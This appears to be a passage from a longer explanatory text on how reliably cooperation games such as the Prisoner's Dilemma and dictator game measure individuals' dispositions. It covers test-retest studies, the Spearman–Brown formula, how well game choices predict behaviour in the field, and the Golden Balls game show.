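Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, followed American workers on Mechanical Turk from November 2015 to December 2019. The workers played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 100, 60, 20 and 0 points in four of the six waves. They also played a dictator game, in which one person divides 100 points with a passive recipient. Finally, they completed the SVO slider, which uses six decisions about dividing points with a stranger to measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes.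 The table shows the correlations between people's results across the years.

| Measure | Two years apart | Four years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one choice | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Dictator game, one choice | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SVO slider, six choices | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Self-reported altruistic acts, 14 questions | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Scores on personality questionnaires were even more stable, with correlations of at least 0.74 over slightly shorter periods. If half of the participants cooperate on each occasion, a correlation of 0.33 means that about two thirds make the same choice both times, compared with half if they chose by tossing a coin.

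People's choices may be inconsistent because their attitudes changed over the years, or because a single choice is a noisy sign of an attitude that stayed much the same. If attitudes drifted steadily, the correlation between a person's two choices would keep falling as the gap between them grew. It fell by only about an eighth as the gap grew from two to four years. Extending that rate of decline backwards gives a correlation of about 0.38 for two choices with no time between them. This estimate is rough because each correlation has a margin of error of 0.08 or 0.09, but it suggests that most of the inconsistency would appear even if no time passed between the choices.

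Choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be less stable than choices in the dictator game because they also depend on what people expect the other player to do. Someone who cares about others as much as before may still switch to defecting because she now expects less cooperation from strangers. The slider measure has the advantage of combining six finely graded decisions. Individually, those decisions had two-year correlations of only 0.26 to 0.57.

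Reigstad and colleagues found that cooperation was about as stable over time in Norway as in the United States, so the instability is probably not limited to Americans.

### Do people who cooperate in one game cooperate in others?

Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, observed the same people in two Prisoner's Dilemmas, a dictator game, a trust game and the related faith game. In a trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. The games were several months apart, so participants were unlikely to be repeating a recent answer. The researchers found strong consistency across the games, both in what people did and in how closely it matched what they expected of others.

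Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand drew a similar conclusion in 2014. As McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) explain in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, 576 people made one decision in each of four roles, as dictator, as sender and returner in a trust game, and as contributor to a public good. They also played games in which they could punish others. The cooperative decisions were correlated with one another, as were the punishing ones, but the two sets were distinct. Peysakhovich and his colleagues called the disposition to cooperate "the cooperative phenotype" and described it as general and stable over time. The cooperative decisions did not include a Prisoner's Dilemma, though the public goods game has a similar structure.

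Other results suggest that people's choices are less consistent. In a 2015 experiment with seven games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, choices in different games had an average correlation of 0.22, and some pairs of games were not significantly correlated. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues report this figure in *Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*.

A correlation of 0.22 is low partly because noise limits how high it could be. Frei and colleagues found a reliability of roughly 0.4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the dictator game. If each game is about that reliable, two games that measured exactly the same disposition would correlate at only about 0.4. The observed 0.22 is a little over half of that maximum, so the games seem to have a good deal in common but not to be interchangeable.

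People are more consistent within one type of game than across different types. Haesevoets and colleagues gave participants one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas that differed in the size of the payoffs, how sharply the players' interests conflicted, and whether both players had the same payoffs. Participants' choices were quite consistent across these versions, though the payoffs also affected them. Differences between people influenced cooperation about as much as differences between payoff matrices.

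Many individual choices can still be inconsistent, as Gächter and colleagues found across their eight games. *Cooperation in public goods games* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2019) compared how people responded to others' cooperation in a public goods game and in two-option dilemmas with matching incentives. A person's average level of cooperation in one task helped predict their average in the other, but 28 percent of responses clearly reversed a preference the same person showed in the other task.

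### Why eight games are better than one

Averages are easier to predict than single choices because random influences partly cancel out. Suppose each choice reflects a lasting disposition, which is the same in every game, plus a random influence that differs from game to game. If any two choices have a correlation of r, the reliability of a total score over k games is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

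This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910. If r is 0.3, eight games give 2.4/3.1, or about 0.77.

| Number of games | Reliability of the total score when r = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.87 |

The first few extra games improve reliability most. Going from one game to four raises it by 0.33, while going from eight to sixteen raises it by only 0.10.

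Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, analysed the choices of 178 first-year psychology students in Belgium. Each student played eight one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with different partners and no feedback. The games set K at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, and each value appeared once with small payoffs and once with payoffs twice as large. The total score had a reliability of 0.80, based on how well the eight choices agreed, which implies an average correlation of 0.33 between any two choices.

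Even a reliability of 0.80 leaves a lot of uncertainty about individuals. The students cooperated in an average of 5.1 of the eight games, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Two students' scores would therefore have to differ by about three games before a researcher could be fairly confident that one was really more cooperative than the other.

Adding games also can't remove an influence that affects all of them. If a student is in a bad mood or misreads the payoff table, all eight choices may be consistent for a reason that will be gone next week. A reliability estimate from a single sitting can therefore overstate how well the score would predict later choices.

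Experience may even change what the games measure. McAuliffe and colleagues had 276 people in Miami make repeated decisions in dictator and trust games. The participants and people who knew them well each described the participants' altruism, trust and trustworthiness. The disposition common to the game decisions was moderately related to both sets of descriptions. When 200 of the participants played again at least a week later, their decisions were at least as consistent with one another as before, but no longer significantly predicted either set of descriptions.

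McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experienced players reveal different traits in the games than new players do. If so, extra games could make a score more reliable but less valid. But the second session had fewer participants, and a significant result followed by a non-significant one doesn't show that the relationship changed.

### From the game to everyday behaviour

The Belgian students also answered questions about twelve kinds of helpful or public-spirited behaviour, including volunteering, giving to charity, protecting the environment, and offering a seat to an elderly passenger. Haesevoets and colleagues correlated single games and the eight-game score with single behaviours and a combined measure of all twelve. Every correlation in the table is an average except the one in the last cell.

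| | One everyday behaviour | All twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| **One game** | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| **Eight games** | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The choice in a single game was almost useless for predicting any particular behaviour, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation. Combining the game measures into one score and the behaviour measures into another raised this to about 8 percent.

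More games of the same kind wouldn't raise the correlation much further. The increase from 0.18 to 0.28 is what the Spearman–Brown reasoning predicts if the extra games only reduce noise. By the same reasoning, an unlimited number of games would give a correlation of about 0.31. Also removing the noise from the measure of everyday behaviour would raise it to about 0.34, which would still leave almost nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

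The same students also played a commons dilemma, in which four people decide how much to take from a shared pool. Their choices across eight versions were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.93, but the total correlated at only 0.12 with how helpful they reported being in everyday life.

Self-reports are a weak test of real behaviour, because someone who wants to look generous can both cooperate in the game and exaggerate her good deeds. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, therefore also observed how people behaved when they didn't know they were still in an experiment. The 2015 version of the paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, describes the procedure. On one day of the week, participants at the London School of Economics reported how often they had helped others in the past. On another day they played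 dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. (In an ultimatum game, the second player can reject the first player's proposed division, which leaves both with nothing.)

On a third day they did an unrelated task, were paid partly in coins, and left the laboratory. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them to do one of five things: help carry boxes, lend a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of those asked, 88 percent helped carry the boxes and 70 percent lent their phone, but only 33 percent gave to the environmental charity.

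Only 1 of 48 correlations between game decisions and behaviour outside the laboratory was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Correlations with self-reported helpfulness were no higher than 0.2. However, each situation involved only 44 to 73 people. With 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, so any single test could easily have missed a weak relationship. The Prisoner's Dilemma was not among the games, so the evidence about it is indirect.

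Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in games and behaviour in the field, according to Haesevoets and colleagues. If half of all people cooperate in a game and half help in some situation outside it, a correlation of 0.14 means 57 percent of the cooperators help, compared with 43 percent of the defectors. The true correlation may be lower, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones.

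### Splitting or stealing on television

Finalists on *Golden Balls*, a British game show that ran from 2007 to 2009, faced the dilemma outside the laboratory. Two finalists each secretly chose whether to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Van den Assem and colleagues analysed the choices of 574 finalists and found that they chose to split 53 percent of the time.

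The game is only a weak Prisoner's Dilemma because P and S are both zero, so a finalist who expects the other to steal loses no money by splitting and can look kind on national television. It also fails the second standard condition, since the two finalists together win the whole jackpot whether one or both of them split. The 53 percent cooperation rate is close to many laboratory rates, but it might have been lower if P had been positive. The finalists had also talked to each other before choosing, and the producers had selected them at auditions.

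The payoffs may also explain why finalists were no more likely to split when they had reason to expect that the other would, a surprising result because conditional cooperation is common in laboratory games. In a weak dilemma, splitting costs a finalist nothing if the other steals and half the jackpot if the other splits, so the expected cost rises with the chance that the other splits. A finalist who likes to return cooperation therefore expects to give up the most money when she is most confident that the other will split.

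Finalists were less likely to split with someone who had tried to vote them off the show, but they didn't seem to punish opponents who had lied about the money they held. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants accepted lying as part of the game, like bluffing in poker, because it wasn't aimed at anyone in particular.

None of the finalists played a laboratory game first, so the programme provides no evidence on whether people who cooperate in the laboratory also cooperate elsewhere. It does show that about half of a very different group of people still cooperated when large sums were at stake.

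### Does the game have to resemble life?

Critics have long argued that the game is too unlike ordinary life to support general conclusions. Kerr (2012) writes in *Social Dilemmas* that Charlan Nemeth and other scholars thought early research had lost momentum by concentrating on small variations of a narrow experiment. Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel warned in 1977 that the game's strategic setting resembles only some situations and frames of mind outside the laboratory.

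Steven Levitt and John List made a broader criticism of games about generosity and cooperation in 2007, which Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez summarise. Participants know that experimenters are watching them, and their decisions may not be truly anonymous. Context affects what people do, and experimenters can't control all of it. The stakes and the participants differ from those in ordinary life. The experimenter also restricts what people can do and for how long. A trader who distrusts a partner can often find another, whereas Anna has to play with Ben.

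Defenders of laboratory experiments, including Armin Falk and James Heckman in 2009 and Colin Camerer in 2011, reply that control makes the results useful. On this view, experimenters run a Prisoner's Dilemma to test what causes cooperation, not to forecast whether a particular participant will give to charity. Because Dal Bó set the continuation probability himself, he could conclude that the prospect of future rounds raised cooperation. Outside the laboratory, people in long relationships also tend to know and like each other better, which makes the causes much harder to separate. Although van den Assem and colleagues studied a television show, they agree that field data rarely allow a clean test of competing theories.

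An experimenter can also add a feature of ordinary life that the game lacks and see whether the result changes. Kerr describes experiments in which Paul van Lange and his colleagues added accidental defections, like missing a special dinner because of a traffic jam. Tit-for-tat works well when every defection is deliberate, but with accidents, cooperation fell and more forgiving strategies did better than strict retaliation. Criticism of the simple game thus helped show when its results apply.

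Burks, who studied truck drivers' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, argues that laboratory behaviour generalises only if people have comparable social identities in mind in both settings, with comparable norms attached to them. A driver who thinks of his partner as a fellow driver may behave differently from one who thinks of him as an anonymous participant.

The defence applies best to experiments that assign people to conditions at random. It gives less support to a claim that one person or country is more cooperative than another, because experimenters don't assign personalities or nationalities. Such a claim needs evidence that the game measures something people also show elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez object to assuming that these particular games reveal how people behave in wider social life, though they consider laboratory experiments in general necessary.

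### Ranking people and comparing groups

A measure can be poor at ranking individuals and still work well for comparing groups. Suppose two towns both have a cooperation rate of 50 percent. In one, half of the people always cooperate and the other half never do. In the other, everyone decides by tossing a coin. A person's first choice predicts all their later choices in the first town, but is no help in predicting them in the second. A random sample of 400 people would still estimate either town's rate to within about 5 percentage points.

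Random changes in individuals can cancel out in a group average. Frei and colleagues found that 14 to 22 percent of participants switched categories of social value orientation between waves, while the group's average score hardly changed. An experiment comparing two sets of instructions can therefore produce a clear result even if many participants would have chosen differently the next day.

Measurement noise hides real relationships in research on individuals. Suppose a personality trait correlates at 0.3 with people's true cooperativeness. If a researcher measures cooperativeness with one choice that has a reliability of 0.33, the expected correlation falls to about 0.17. She would then need about three times as many participants to detect it, and might wrongly conclude that the trait doesn't matter. Having each participant play several games would cost less than recruiting the extra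 participants.

Biases that affect everyone in a group equally, such as the friendlier translation described earlier, distort comparisons between groups but not the ranking of people within one. Adding more games won't correct them.

Individuals' choices in games are only weakly linked to their everyday behaviour. If this is mainly because individual choices are noisy, group averages could still predict differences between groups quite well, but averaging won't help if the game measures something else. Researchers can investigate this by comparing groups' results in the game with what the groups do together. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues did so in Ethiopia in 2010, using a public goods game, and found that groups with more conditional cooperators managed their shared forests more successfully.
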